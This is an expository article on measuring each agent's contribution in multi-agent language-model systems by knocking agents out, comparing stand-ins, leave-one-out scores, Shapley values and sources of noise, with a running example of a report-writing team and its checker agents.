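# Knocking out individual agents to attribute outcomes in multi-agent AI systems

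## What it means to remove an agent from an AI pipeline

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents work on one task. An agent is a component, usually a large language model with a role, instructions and tools, that reads messages and writes messages or takes actions. Developers have built these systems to write software, research questions on the web and work through medical cases. When a system succeeds or fails, its operator often wants to know which agent was responsible. One way to find out is to remove an agent, run the system again and compare the outcomes. This is called a removal test or knockout, and many researchers call it ablation.

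Removing an agent addresses a problem older than language models. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, treat it as credit assignment, which means tracing a late or collective result back to individual decisions. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, have worked on credit assignment since the 1980s. Some of their methods compared the reward a team earned with the reward it would have earned without one member's contribution. Language models complicate this comparison because changing one message can alter every message that follows.

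### How a team of agents runs

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) describe each agent by its model, a prompt that fixes its role, its tools, the other agents it can reach, and any task it starts with. Each agent has its own conversation with the model and cannot see another agent's reasoning or chat history. Agents communicate only through messages and files in a shared folder. In their software, each agent has a queue. When a new task or message arrives, the agent's model reads it and responds, the software carries out any tool calls, and the agent goes idle until something else arrives. The run ends when all the queues are empty or time runs out.

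Their standard team for programming tasks has one project manager and eight coders. The manager reads the task, looks through the existing code, divides the work into eight modules and assigns one to each coder. The coders have no links to one another. The manager is an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and assembles their results. According to *InconLens* (2026), systems with a central orchestrator are among the most widely used, and the orchestrator typically also monitors progress and decides whether to continue, change strategy or stop.

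*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes another layout, the prompt chain, in which the result of one model call goes into the prompt of the next. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested teams of peers who share their findings between rounds, teams whose workers are linked to both an orchestrator and each other, and teams whose members don't communicate, where the system returns the first successful attempt. The layout affects what a removal does. If one of several independent workers is removed, the rest carry on, but a team may not run at all without its orchestrator.

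Some agents, such as checkers, monitors and guardrails, supervise the task without doing any of it. We call them safeguards here. A safeguard can change the outcome only when there is an error or an unsafe action to catch (a "demand").

A trace is the full record of one run, with every message, tool call and result in order. Even a small job produces a sizable trace. OpenAI's *Tracing*, a documentation page for developers, describes a run of 1 minute 37 seconds in which a main agent delegated work to two subagents. The trace contains 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, and the three agents used 252,468 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The subagents worked at the same time, one running a command while the other fetched documents. The main agent used about half the tokens. Readers can tell from token counts where the money was spent, but very little about which agent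 made the result good or bad.

Some traces are too incomplete to diagnose a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 184 failures from an earlier collection that recorded what the agents wrote but not what they read. They concluded that a developer could not reliably identify which agent and step had caused the failure in at least 21% of these cases. Their own traces include each agent's full input, output and tool logs, along with the system's prompts and code.

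### Why the outcome does not show who caused it

A run is usually judged only as a whole, such as by whether the answer was right, the program passed its tests, or the report contained a false claim. Jiang and colleagues point out that this score does not include each agent's true share of the outcome, and that no standard benchmark exists for checking a proposed division.

Tracing a failure to one agent is hard partly because errors often surface late. In their survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent's error often has no visible effect at first, but later agents build on it, and it appears some steps later as a failure of the whole system. For example, if a researcher agent misreads a date and a writer agent builds a paragraph around it, the user complains about the paragraph, even though the writer did its job.

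Often more than one agent makes a mistake in a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts, who could read the full logs, mark the agent and step to blame in each of 184 cases. In many of the logs several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to decide which mistake was serious enough to cause the failure. This took them 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, and they were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their annotations.

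A bad outcome can also come from something that no agent did. In one experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues asked for a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs under a limit. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. When Anthropic's model Mythos Preview worked alone, its program caught about 59 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than the program produced by a nine-agent team of the same model. Agents in the team less often ran the assembled program on real data, less often noticed the patients it missed, and less often tried to fix the problem when they did notice. Using a statistical analysis of observed runs from several models, the researchers estimated that these behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference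 between teams and single agents. On a second task, a news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. In the sepsis task, each coder may have delivered exactly the module the manager asked for. Knocking out any one of them would mainly show that the program needs its module, and would not reveal the missing test.

### Three questions that removal tests are used to answer

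"Which agent made the difference?" can mean at least three things.

- How much does an agent contribute on average, over many tasks? A developer needs this to decide which agent to improve, replace or drop.
- Which agent, at which step, broke this particular run? This is the debugging question.
- Who is responsible for the outcome? Here it matters what each agent's job was, and what the people who set up the system could have foreseen.

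It would be convenient if one test settled all of them, but an answer to one can be a poor guide to another.

Take average contribution and the single broken run. Suppose a team succeeds on 60% of tasks without its search agent and on 90% with it. The search agent is plainly valuable. It may also be the agent that broke yesterday's run, by returning a forged document, and no average over other tasks can rule that out. The two questions even call for different experiments. Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error as an action such that, if one replaces it with a correct action and lets the rest of the run follow correctly, failure turns into success; where there are several, they pick the earliest. That test corrects an agent at one step and keeps it in the team. Removing the agent altogether might leave the run just as broken, for want of any search results. (Finding the decisive step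 from a trace is hard in any case: the best automated method that Chen and colleagues tried, which had full traces and could re-execute the system, found it about a third of the time.)

Jiang and colleagues found experimental evidence of a similar split between how much an agent contributes and how much damage it can do. They scored each agent's contribution by tracing which pieces of content the final answer relied on. Then they planted false statements in one agent's output at a time and measured how far the team's score fell. Over four workflows of 50 cases each, the two rankings of agents mostly agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 when the planted errors were of medium or high strength. But some agents that did little of the explicit work had enough control over the workflow to make the whole system fail when corrupted. A developer who looked only at contribution would have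 ranked those agents among the least concerning.

Responsibility is different from both. Suppose a researcher agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier, whose job is to catch invented facts, lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the researcher made the decisive error, because its action was the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues place the decisive step at the verifier, because the run was still recoverable until the verifier missed its chance. The two groups could agree about every event in the trace, and about what would have happened under every correction, and still name different agents, because Chen and colleagues' definition includes a view about agents' duties. Reruns can't show that a verifier ought to have caught something, since that duty comes from the role somebody gave it.

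Qi and colleagues note that most methods for diagnosing failures also assume a single cause. In the case of the researcher and the verifier, such a method would attribute the failure to only one of them, even though both got something wrong.

### The outcome function

A removal test needs a definite quantity to compare. The usual one comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of what groups can achieve together. Call the full set of agents N, and call the agents that remain active in a given run a coalition, S. In the formulation of Lu and colleagues, with the notation slightly simplified, the value of a coalition is

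v(S) = E[ G(τ) ]

where τ is the trace that the agents in S produce on a task when all the others are absent, G is a rule that turns a trace into a score, and E is the average over two things: the tasks the system faces, and the randomness of the models and their environment. If G gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, v(S) is just the success rate of that coalition. The whole team's success rate is v(N). The leave-one-out score of an agent is v(N) minus the value of the team without that agent, and the Shapley value averages such differences over all the orders in which the team could assemble.

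Averaging over repeated runs matters because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a team that succeeds with an agent and fails once without it may only have been unlucky. If the true success rate is 80%, an estimate from 100 independent runs has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates, one with the agent and one without, has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so an apparent drop from 80% to 75% is little evidence that removing the agent had an effect. Lu and colleagues used 100 tasks for each benchmark and ran each configuration three times. The number of configurations also grows quickly, since five agents already form 31 non-empty coalitions.

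The ranking of agents can also depend on the score used, so a claim about how much an agent contributes needs to name the score. Lu and colleagues studied MDTeamGPT, a team of agents that simulates a medical consultation, by swapping the model behind one agent at a time. They scored the results for diagnostic accuracy and for ethical reasoning, and the two scores ranked the agents in nearly opposite orders. Swapping the Specialist's model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest improvement of any swap. The same change to the Safety Reviewer lowered both scores.

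v(S) is the result of a different run, not of the original run with a piece cut out. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows formally that removing an agent changes what the agents after it observe, unless its message reaches none of them. A writer agent that receives no sources still writes something, which may be better or worse than one would guess from the original trace. For the same reason, v(S) is not fully defined until someone specifies what the remaining agents receive in place of the missing messages, whether nothing, an empty message or another model's output.

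Of the three questions, v(S) bears most directly on average contribution. A single failed run involves one task and one set of random outcomes, and averaging discards those details.

### A running example

The rest of this discussion uses an invented team of four agents that writes short reports. Researcher R gathers sources, and writer W turns them into a draft. Two checkers, C1 and C2, independently read the draft for errors.

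In this example, every draft contains an error, and a working checker always finds it. If either checker flags the error, it is corrected before the report goes out. The task therefore succeeds exactly when R, W and at least one of the two checkers work. Real drafts are sometimes clean and real checkers sometimes miss errors, but here every run needs a working checker and the outcome doesn't depend on chance.

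The outcome function v(S) is 1 if coalition S contains R, W and at least one checker, and 0 otherwise. Four agents make 16 possible coalitions, counting the empty one, and only three succeed: R and W with C1, R and W with C2, and the full team. The earlier questions remain distinct even in this small example, because W writes the error into every draft but no coalition succeeds without W.

Now suppose that C2 has silently stopped working. Perhaps somebody made a mistake while editing its instructions, and it now approves every draft it reads. C1 still finds every error, so the system still succeeds every time. Reliability engineers call a fault like this a latent failure, because it has no visible effect until something else goes wrong as well. The operator sees a 100% success rate and wrongly believes that both checkers are working.

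## What takes the removed agent's place

In the running example, every coalition without the researcher R has value 0, which assumes that the writer W fails without R's sources. On a familiar subject, W might succeed using what its model learned in training. If a cheaper model looked for sources in R's place, the loss might be small. A developer could describe any of these tests as "removing the researcher".

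The result of a knockout depends on what replaces the removed agent. A developer can delete the agent's messages, substitute a fixed default, sample a different message from the same agent, or put another model in the role. Some researchers have a model predict how the new run would have gone instead of running it. These methods measure different quantities and sometimes rank the same agents differently.

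### Deletion and empty messages

The simplest choice is to delete the agent, either by taking it out of the configuration or by leaving its place in later prompts empty. A variant inserts a placeholder with no useful content, so that later agents can still see that another agent had a turn. *The Trace Is the State* removed the first agent's message in a chain of three on 150 maths questions, and found no detectable difference between leaving the message empty and using a placeholder (p = 0.92). This result covers only one workflow. What replaces the message probably matters more in a pipeline where later agents treat a missing verdict as approval.

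Lu and colleagues note that when a team cannot run without its orchestrator, some researchers give the reduced coalition a value of zero. This combines the orchestrator's planning and message passing in one score, so an orchestrator that plans badly but passes messages along would still get a very high score.

Deleting an agent also removes the useful and harmful parts of its messages together. Chun and Ahmed (2026), in *What Do Agents Communicate?*, tried to separate them. They sorted the text that agents sent one another into five categories, including answers, reasoning and verification, and reran the teams with one category masked. As a control, they masked random spans of the same average length, which changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points for one of their two models. With that model, in a chain of three agents without assigned roles, masking the answers raised accuracy on maths problems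 from about 33% to 50%. With the other model, masking the reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points in a chain whose agents had no roles and lowered it by 19 points in a chain whose agents had roles. Replacing a whole agent with an empty message would have combined such effects into one number.

Their figures for rarer categories are hard to accept. Statements that an answer was unchanged appeared in under 1% of messages in one set of coding runs. Masking them supposedly raised accuracy by 70.42 points from 34.88%, which would put it above 100%.

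### A fixed default action

Researchers were choosing stand-ins long before language models. In the early 2000s Kagan Tumer and David Wolpert, at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked on training large groups of simple learning agents. If every agent learns from the whole group's score, each one receives a reward that depends mostly on what the others did. Their remedy, now known as the difference reward, compares the group's score with the score it would have had if one agent had made a fixed default move. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, write it in essentially this form:

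D_i = G(z) − G(z with i's action replaced by c_i)

Here z is the joint move of all the agents, G is the group's score, and c_i is the default chosen for agent i. The second term does not depend on what agent i did, so if the other agents' moves stay fixed, any change by agent i that raises D_i raises G by the same amount. Tumer and Wolpert point out that this holds for any choice of c_i.

The freedom to choose a default is harmless in training, but in attribution it changes how much an agent appears to have contributed. Suppose the group scores 10 with agent i's actual move, 7 if the agent does nothing, and 10 if it makes a competent routine move. Agent i's contribution is then 3 if the default is to do nothing, but 0 if the default is the routine move. Either default would work for training because both reward the same moves. Since each agent has its own default, the choice of defaults can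 also change how the agents rank.

In the running example, the apparent effect of removing both checkers can depend heavily on what replaces them. If a developer replaces C1 and C2 with a default that approves every draft, the error gets through and the task fails. If the default instead reports an error every time, W is sent back to look for it and may well find it, since every draft in the example does contain one. Removing both checkers might then appear to have no effect.

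The original method also edits the record of a run instead of running the system again. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox (2011)* describes a version that sets every state the agent affected to zero and leaves the rest of the record unchanged. The resulting difference loosely resembles the effect of the agent never having existed, but the altered record may not be a history that could have happened. In the running example, R's message affected W's draft and both checkers' verdicts, so this procedure would blank all of them, whereas in a rerun W and the checkers would respond to R's absence.

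### The agent's own alternatives

A default is often hard to choose. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, give this as one reason to avoid defaults altogether. Another is cost, because every agent's difference reward needs its own simulation. Their method, COMA, compares what an agent did with what the same agent might have done instead. In slightly simplified notation, agent i's advantage is

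A_i(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ_a π_i(a | h_i) · Q(s, u with i's action replaced by a)

where s is the state of the environment, u is the joint action, and h_i is what agent i has seen and done so far. π_i(a | h_i) is the probability that the agent takes action a given that history. Q is a critic, a neural network trained to estimate the team's future reward. The sum is therefore the average value of the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely it was to take each one, with the other agents' actions held fixed.

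For example, suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the critic assigns them values of 10, 6 and 0. The average weighted by probability is 6.8, so the first action has an advantage of 3.2, the second −0.8 and the third −6.8.

Tumer and Wolpert had already proposed a score of the same form, which they called the aristocrat utility. They tested it on a problem in which each agent decides whether one imperfect measuring device should join a group, with the goal of making the devices' errors cancel out. Agents that learned from this score did better than agents whose score used a fixed default, and with 1,000 agents the result was up to twenty times better than that of a simple search. Tumer and Wolpert also used fixed defaults because the average is sometimes hard to compute. Foerster and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using the critic, which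 estimates the value of all of one agent's actions in a single pass. COMA performed better on average than other methods of its type in StarCraft battles where a separate agent controlled each unit.

When the agent's own alternative actions are the stand-in, the score shows whether the agent made a better choice than it usually does, not whether the team needs it. An agent's advantages always average to zero over its own choices, as they do for the three actions above (0.5 × 3.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 6.8 = 0). An agent that always takes the same action therefore has an advantage of zero every time, however good the action is. In the running example, C1 always flags the error, so its advantage is always zero, even after C2 has stopped working and every report depends on C1.

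### Changing one message and running on

COMA can average over actions because a StarCraft unit has a short list of them. A language model's action is a whole message, and nobody can list every message it might have written. *The Trace Is the State* (whose method is called C3) samples a few instead. It also replaces the critic's prediction with actual runs:

1. Run the team normally and record everything each agent reads and writes.
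2. Go back to the point just before one message, and have the same agent write several alternatives from the same context.
3. Insert each alternative, let the later agents finish the task several times, and average the final scores.
4. Subtract from each alternative's average the average score of the other alternatives.

The replay fixes only the record up to the chosen message, so later agents can respond freely to the change. For the scores to be unbiased, the record has to include everything that affects the later steps, such as tool results, memory, and decisions about which agent acts next. The replay can resample random components. But if an agent has changed a live database, restoring the conversation text does not undo that change, and the scores may be biased.

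*The Trace Is the State* argues formally against valuing a message by deleting it, because deletion changes what later agents read. If an agent never writes an empty message and later agents read its messages word for word, the distributions of their prompts with and without the deletion are as far apart as possible. How much this distorts the message's score depends on how differently the later agents perform on the two kinds of prompt, and the distortion can be zero if they perform equally well on both.

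The argument is easier to see with the score split in two. Let q(m) be the team's expected score after a particular message m, q(∅) its score after a deletion, and q̄ its average score over the messages the agent might have written. Then

q(m) − q(∅) = [q(m) − q̄] + [q̄ − q(∅)]

The first bracket is how much better this message was than the agent's usual one. The second is the value of having the agent there at all. If q(m) is 0.8, q̄ is 0.7 and q(∅) is 0.4, deletion credits the message with 0.4, of which 0.3 is for the agent's presence. The second bracket is the same for every message the agent could have written at that step, so deletion still ranks those messages correctly. But it differs between agents, so it can distort comparisons between one agent's message and another's. More runs do not remove this distortion, because they only make the estimate of the second bracket more precise.

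Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the developer wants to know. The method is meant to train agents to write better messages, and the second bracket is an unwanted addition for that purpose. But someone deciding whether to keep an agent needs the second bracket, which is the value of the agent's presence. It is all that remains after averaging over the agent's messages, because the first bracket averages to zero.

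In the 150 maths questions mentioned earlier, the absolute difference between the agent's average score and the score after deletion, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.20 on the 52 questions where the first agent's message both had a strong influence and affected the score, and 0.135 on the other 98. Some of this difference is noise from the small number of runs per question. The signed average over the 52 questions was only +0.02, because deletion helped on some questions and hurt on others. A developer who looked only at the signed average would conclude that the first agent hardly mattered.

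Running the alternatives worked better than predicting their value in a test on a two-agent team, in which one agent writes a plan and the other solves the problem. With four runs per alternative, C3's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference ranking from sixteen fresh runs. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached only 0.29, and it still trailed C3 when given up to four times as much data. Two sixteen-run reference rankings had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the highest score that could be expected.

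Alternatives to an agent's message are harder to rank reliably in longer chains. When the runs for the first agent's message were split into two halves, the rankings from each half had a correlation of 0.64 in the two-agent chain, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. Measurement noise grew somewhat, but the correlation fell mainly because the alternatives barely differed in value. In the chain of ten, the first agent only restates the problem.

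*The Trace Is the State* also reports that C3 is useful for training. The two-agent team trained with it solved 82.8% of problems on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems, against 74.5% for the stronger of two other methods, which gave every message in a run the same score. Each message could be at most 512 tokens long. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already solved 88.5% and C3 raised that to 89.5%, so much of the gain at 512 tokens probably came from learning to fit the work into a short message. At the longer limit, C3 used 37% fewer training tokens than a method with a critic, because it reruns only what comes after the changed message.

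### Another model or prompt in the same role

A developer who wants to know whether a cheaper model would do an agent's job can replace the agent with that model, with the same role, instructions and tools. The team keeps its structure, so the developer can test even an orchestrator this way.

Lu and colleagues compared four protocols on the same teams: removing the agent, swapping its model, giving it an improved prompt, and having a language model judge what would happen without it. Their agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the replacement was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company. An automated optimiser wrote the improved prompts. To summarise how each protocol divided the credit, they computed the entropy of the agents' Shapley values, ignoring whether each value was positive or negative. An entropy of 1 means that all agents have equal shares, and 0 means that one agent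 has everything. These are the results for PlanCraft, a benchmark of crafting tasks from the game Minecraft:

| Protocol | Independent agents | Peers | Orchestrator | Orchestrator and linked workers | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 | 2.17 million |
| Simulated absence | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.41 million |
| Another model | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 | 1.51 million |
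| Improved prompt | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 | 8.13 million |

In the teams with an orchestrator, removing agents concentrated the credit, because these teams depend on one agent to function. Swapping models spread the credit out, because a model was still doing the orchestrator's job. The reverse was true among peers, where swapping models gave the more concentrated result.

A score from a model swap also depends on which substitute the developer chose. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, replacing the model behind one to three agents raised success by 1.5 to 6.5 points. On a set of programming problems, success fell from 68.25% with one agent replaced to 57.75% with four. Larger substitutes were not consistently better. Such a test measures the difference between two particular models in one role, and a third model could reverse the sign of the score.

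The stand-in should match the change the developer plans to make. An earlier method used removal scores to decide which agent's prompt to improve, but an agent that the team cannot run without may already have a good prompt. When Lu and colleagues let this method pick one agent, success averaged 44.2% across their benchmarks. Picking the agent by the measured effect of the improved prompt gave an average of 48.0%.

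The same thing happened with the medical team MDTeamGPT. Replacing the model behind three agents (the Specialist, the Triage agent and one of the reviewers) raised the ethics score by 4 points without lowering diagnostic accuracy. Removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. Someone who knew only that these agents' models were lowering the ethics score might have removed the agents and lowered it further.

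### Predicting the absence instead of running it

Reruns take a lot of computation, so a language model can instead estimate what would have happened without an agent. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for debates, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The method, IntrospecLOO, adds one round after the debate ends, in which a prompt tells each remaining agent to disregard a named agent's response and update its answer. The difference between the old and new results is the named agent's estimated contribution.

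By Cui and colleagues' formulas, repeating a three-round debate without one of its five agents uses tokens equal to about 36 responses, plus the question for each agent. The extra round uses far fewer, equal to 4 responses plus the new instruction. They conclude that its results are generally close to those of actually removing the agent.

The paper's own results are more mixed. In a debate among two strong and two weak models on multiple-choice questions, removing a strong model cut accuracy from 59.0% to 32.4%, and simulating the removal cut it to 31.5%. With one strong and three weak models on school maths problems, removing the strong model cut accuracy from 56.8% to 32.0%, but simulating the removal cut it only to 46.8%, a drop less than half as large. In a three-agent debate on the same kind of problem, the real removal left accuracy almost unchanged (76.1% to 75.7%), while the simulated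 one raised it to 81.1%.

Cui and colleagues also plotted the differences between the two methods, and took the fact that the points lay within the "limits of agreement" as confirmation that the methods agreed. But those limits are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of those differences, so most points will fall inside them even if the two methods disagree badly.

Simulated removal probably understates the loss. By the end of a debate, each agent has read the removed agent's answers and revised its own in response, and other agents' messages may repeat the same ideas. Telling agents to disregard one response doesn't undo this. In a real rerun without the strong model, the weak models would never have seen its solution.

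In a much more severe test of the general idea, Lu and colleagues had a language model judge the outcome for every possible coalition, including those with several agents missing, and compared its judgements with real runs. On PlanCraft the two disagreed in 30% to 52% of cases. In most of these, the judge predicted success but the real team failed.

A stronger judge did not fix this. Agreement was measured with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. For teams of peers, GPT-5-mini scored 0.78 and the more capable GPT-5.4 scored −10.21. For teams with an orchestrator, every judge scored far below zero. The judges still ranked those coalitions in roughly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.80, but when the workers also had links to each other, the correlations were close to zero.

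Cui and colleagues removed one agent at a time from question-answering debates and had the debaters themselves revise their answers. These results do not directly refute that work, but they make it unsafe to apply the method to teams that plan and act. Simulated absence might help shortlist agents for a real test, but it is a poor choice for safeguards because it tends to predict success when the team would fail.

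### When the other agents fill the gap

Even when nothing replaces a removed agent, the other agents may still do its work. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes a system that answers questions such as how common high blood pressure is among American adults. One agent clarifies the question, another finds a public dataset, a third analyses it and a fourth writes the report. An orchestrator coordinates them. The researchers removed one of the four agents at a time and left the orchestrator to fill the gap. For each of 50 questions, a language model then compared the full team's report with the reduced team's, without being told which was which.

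The results depended heavily on the model behind the agents. With GPT-OSS-120B, the full team beat the team without the analysis agent on factual consistency for 96% of questions. With GPT-4o mini, it won on factual consistency for only 42%, although it still won on completeness for 88%. The scoring rule counts a tie as half a win, so the 42% means that the reduced team did slightly better on factual consistency, if anything. With 50 questions, 42% is also within ordinary chance variation around 50%, so the safest conclusion is that removing the agent made no clear difference to factual consistency. Montazeri and colleagues instead interpret the 42% as a sign that GPT-4o mini depends on the analysis agent for factual consistency.

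They also counted between 243 and 280 complete failures after removing the discovery or analysis agent, and concluded that these two agents are critical. The count comes from the judge's explanations. It can't be the number of failed reports per removed agent, because five models and 50 questions give only 250 reports.

A low score in a test like this can mean either that the agent's work contributed little or that the orchestrator did the same work nearly as well. Suppose a team succeeds on 80% of tasks with its analysis agent, on 75% when the orchestrator does the analysis, and on 30% when nobody does. The removal score is 5 points, although the analysis is worth 50, because the score excludes whatever the team recovers by compensating for the agent's absence.

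Five points is the right number for a developer who wants to drop the agent to save money, since the orchestrator would go on compensating after the change. But it is a misleading measure of how much the analysis contributed to a finished report. To measure that contribution, the developer has to stop the other agents from taking over the analysis, for example by forbidding the orchestrator to analyse data, and then check the trace to confirm that it didn't do so.

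Compensation matters most for safeguards, because other agents may step in only when they can detect that a safeguard is missing. Suppose the team in the running example also had an orchestrator that reads the draft itself whenever a checker's verdict is missing. Deleting both checkers would then do no harm, and the developer might conclude that the team can cope without them. But a checker that has silently broken still sends a verdict. C2 approves every draft, so its failure would not prompt the orchestrator to read the draft. To test this kind of failure, the developer has to replace the checker's verdict with an approval instead of deleting the checker.

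## Scoring agents: leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Once a developer has chosen an outcome score and a stand-in, every coalition S has a value v(S). To turn these values into one number per agent, researchers mostly use either the leave-one-out score or the Shapley value.

### The two formulas

The leave-one-out score of agent i is

LOO_i = v(N) − v(N without i)

In the running example, while both checkers still work, the full team has a value of 1. When an agent is removed, nothing takes its place. Removing either R or W makes the team fail, so each of them scores 1 − 0 = 1. Without C1, C2 still catches the error and the report goes out corrected, so C1 scores 1 − 1 = 0. C2 scores 0 for the same reason.

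These scores add up to 2, although the team produced a value of only 1. Leave-one-out scores need not sum to the team's total, because every essential agent gets credit for the whole success, while two agents that can replace each other get none.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, does add up. Imagine assembling the team one agent at a time. The change in v when an agent joins is that agent's contribution. It depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Skill Worth?*, write it in essentially this form:

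φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_π [ v(P with i) − v(P) ]

Here n is the number of agents, π runs over the n! orders in which they can join, and P is the set of agents that join before i in that order.

Four agents can join in 24 orders. In each order the value rises from 0 to 1 exactly once, when R, W and at least one checker are all present, and the agent that joins at that moment has a contribution of 1. For C1 to be that agent, R and W must already be there and C2 must not. Only two orders fit:

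- R, W, C1, C2
- W, R, C1, C2

C1's Shapley value is therefore 2/24, or 1/12, and C2's is the same. R completes the team in the six orders in which it joins last and the four in which it joins third, after W and one checker, so its value is 10/24, or 5/12. W's value is the same. The four values add up to 1.

Many orders lead to the same comparison, so it saves work to sum over coalitions instead:

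φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs over the coalitions that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in S join before i. Adding C1 changes the outcome only when S = {R, W}. That coalition's weight is 2! · 1! / 4! = 2/24, which gives 1/12 again.

### What the Shapley value guarantees

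The Shapley value is the only scoring rule with all four of these properties:

- The scores add up to the value of the full team minus the value of an empty one (efficiency).
- Two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same score (symmetry).
- An agent that adds nothing to any coalition scores zero (the null-player property).
- If the outcome score is the sum of two others, each agent's score is the sum of its scores on those two (linearity).

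Leave-one-out scores have every property on this list except efficiency, so the choice between the formulas depends largely on whether the scores have to add up to the team's value. They do if somebody is dividing a fixed reward among agents, for instance to train them, but not if a developer is deciding whether to drop one agent. Dropping R would reduce the team's value from 1 to 0, and no single removal would lower it by 5/12.

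*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how to divide a reward with an escape game. One agent loses 1 by pulling a lever, which lets the other go through a door and collect 10. Together they gain 9, and neither can gain anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5 and the agent at the door should transfer 5.5 to the other. For longer tasks, the agents estimate their own shares after the run. But the paper's formula for this step uses the same difference for every coalition, which is the full team's reward minus its reward without the agent. Since the coalition weights add up to 1, the result is the leave-one-out score. In the escape game, each agent would score 9, for a total of 18, although the team gained only 9.

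An agent that lowers the team's score on average has a negative Shapley value. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using negative values as a training penalty. If either of two agents could do the whole job alone, the Shapley value gives each half the credit. The paper suggests that an agent that duplicates another's work gets almost no credit, which is true of leave-one-out but not of the Shapley value in general.

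### Cost and sampling

For a team of ten, leave-one-out needs 11 configurations (the full team and ten reduced ones), while the exact Shapley value needs all 1,024 coalitions. With 100 tasks and three runs of each, leave-one-out takes 3,300 runs and the exact Shapley value takes 307,200.

A developer who can't test every coalition can sample random orders instead. Each order yields one contribution for every agent, and the average over many orders approaches the Shapley value. Small shares need many samples to estimate precisely. C1's contribution is 1 in one order out of twelve and 0 in the rest, so an estimate from 100 random orders has a standard error of 0.028, a third of the true value. In a team of ten, sampling saves only a moderate amount of work, because 100 orders can include as many as 612 of the 1,024 coalitions. With 20 agents, sampling is essential, because 100 orders include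 at most 1,742 of more than a million coalitions.

Li and colleagues found ways to reduce the number of runs each sampled order needs. They were scoring the parts of a skill, a document of rules, examples and scripts that an agent follows, but the same methods would work for a team. They run every step of an order on the same small set of tasks. Scores usually vary more from task to task than they change when one part is added, and comparing steps on the same tasks cancels much of that variation. They also stop adding parts once the score is close enough to that of the complete skill, and count the remaining parts as contributing nothing. For a skill with 50 parts, 40 tasks and 10 orders, the full calculation would take 40,800 runs, because they score each order under two kinds of deletion. By their formula, the shortcuts reduce this to about 1,900.

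Stopping early is risky because the threshold limits only the combined contribution of the remaining parts. If one helps and another does equal harm, both get zero.

Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by computing a Shapley-style score from a single trace of which pieces of content the final answer relied on. In a medical question-answering team of three agents, this used 85.7% fewer model calls than running every coalition, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.81 (Kendall's measure, where 1 means identical order). The score equals the ordinary Shapley value only under certain conditions, such as when the order in which the agents work makes no difference. The method also relies on a language model to judge which pieces of content support which others.

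### Noise

Two runs of the same configuration can give different results even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next token. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build web software, compared two set-ups that differed only after a failed first attempt. The first attempts should therefore have matched, but on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%), one passed and the other failed.

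Many such switches cancel out in an average, but not all of them. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated each evaluation ten times and found that the best and worst success rates for the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, which is at least as large as many leave-one-out scores.

If every coalition's success rate has a standard error of 4 points, as in the earlier example with 100 runs, a leave-one-out score in a team of five has a standard error of 5.7 points, because it depends on two measurements. A Shapley value combines 31 measurements and has a standard error of about 1.7 points, but it also takes about five times as many runs. Using those 3,100 runs on leave-one-out's six configurations would reduce its standard error to about 2.5 points, so most of the Shapley value's extra precision comes from running the system more often.

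Some researchers prefer the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) compared these scores as measures of each training example's value to a model. The ranking from its Banzhaf estimator settled much faster than the rankings from two Shapley estimators.

### Scores that follow the workflow

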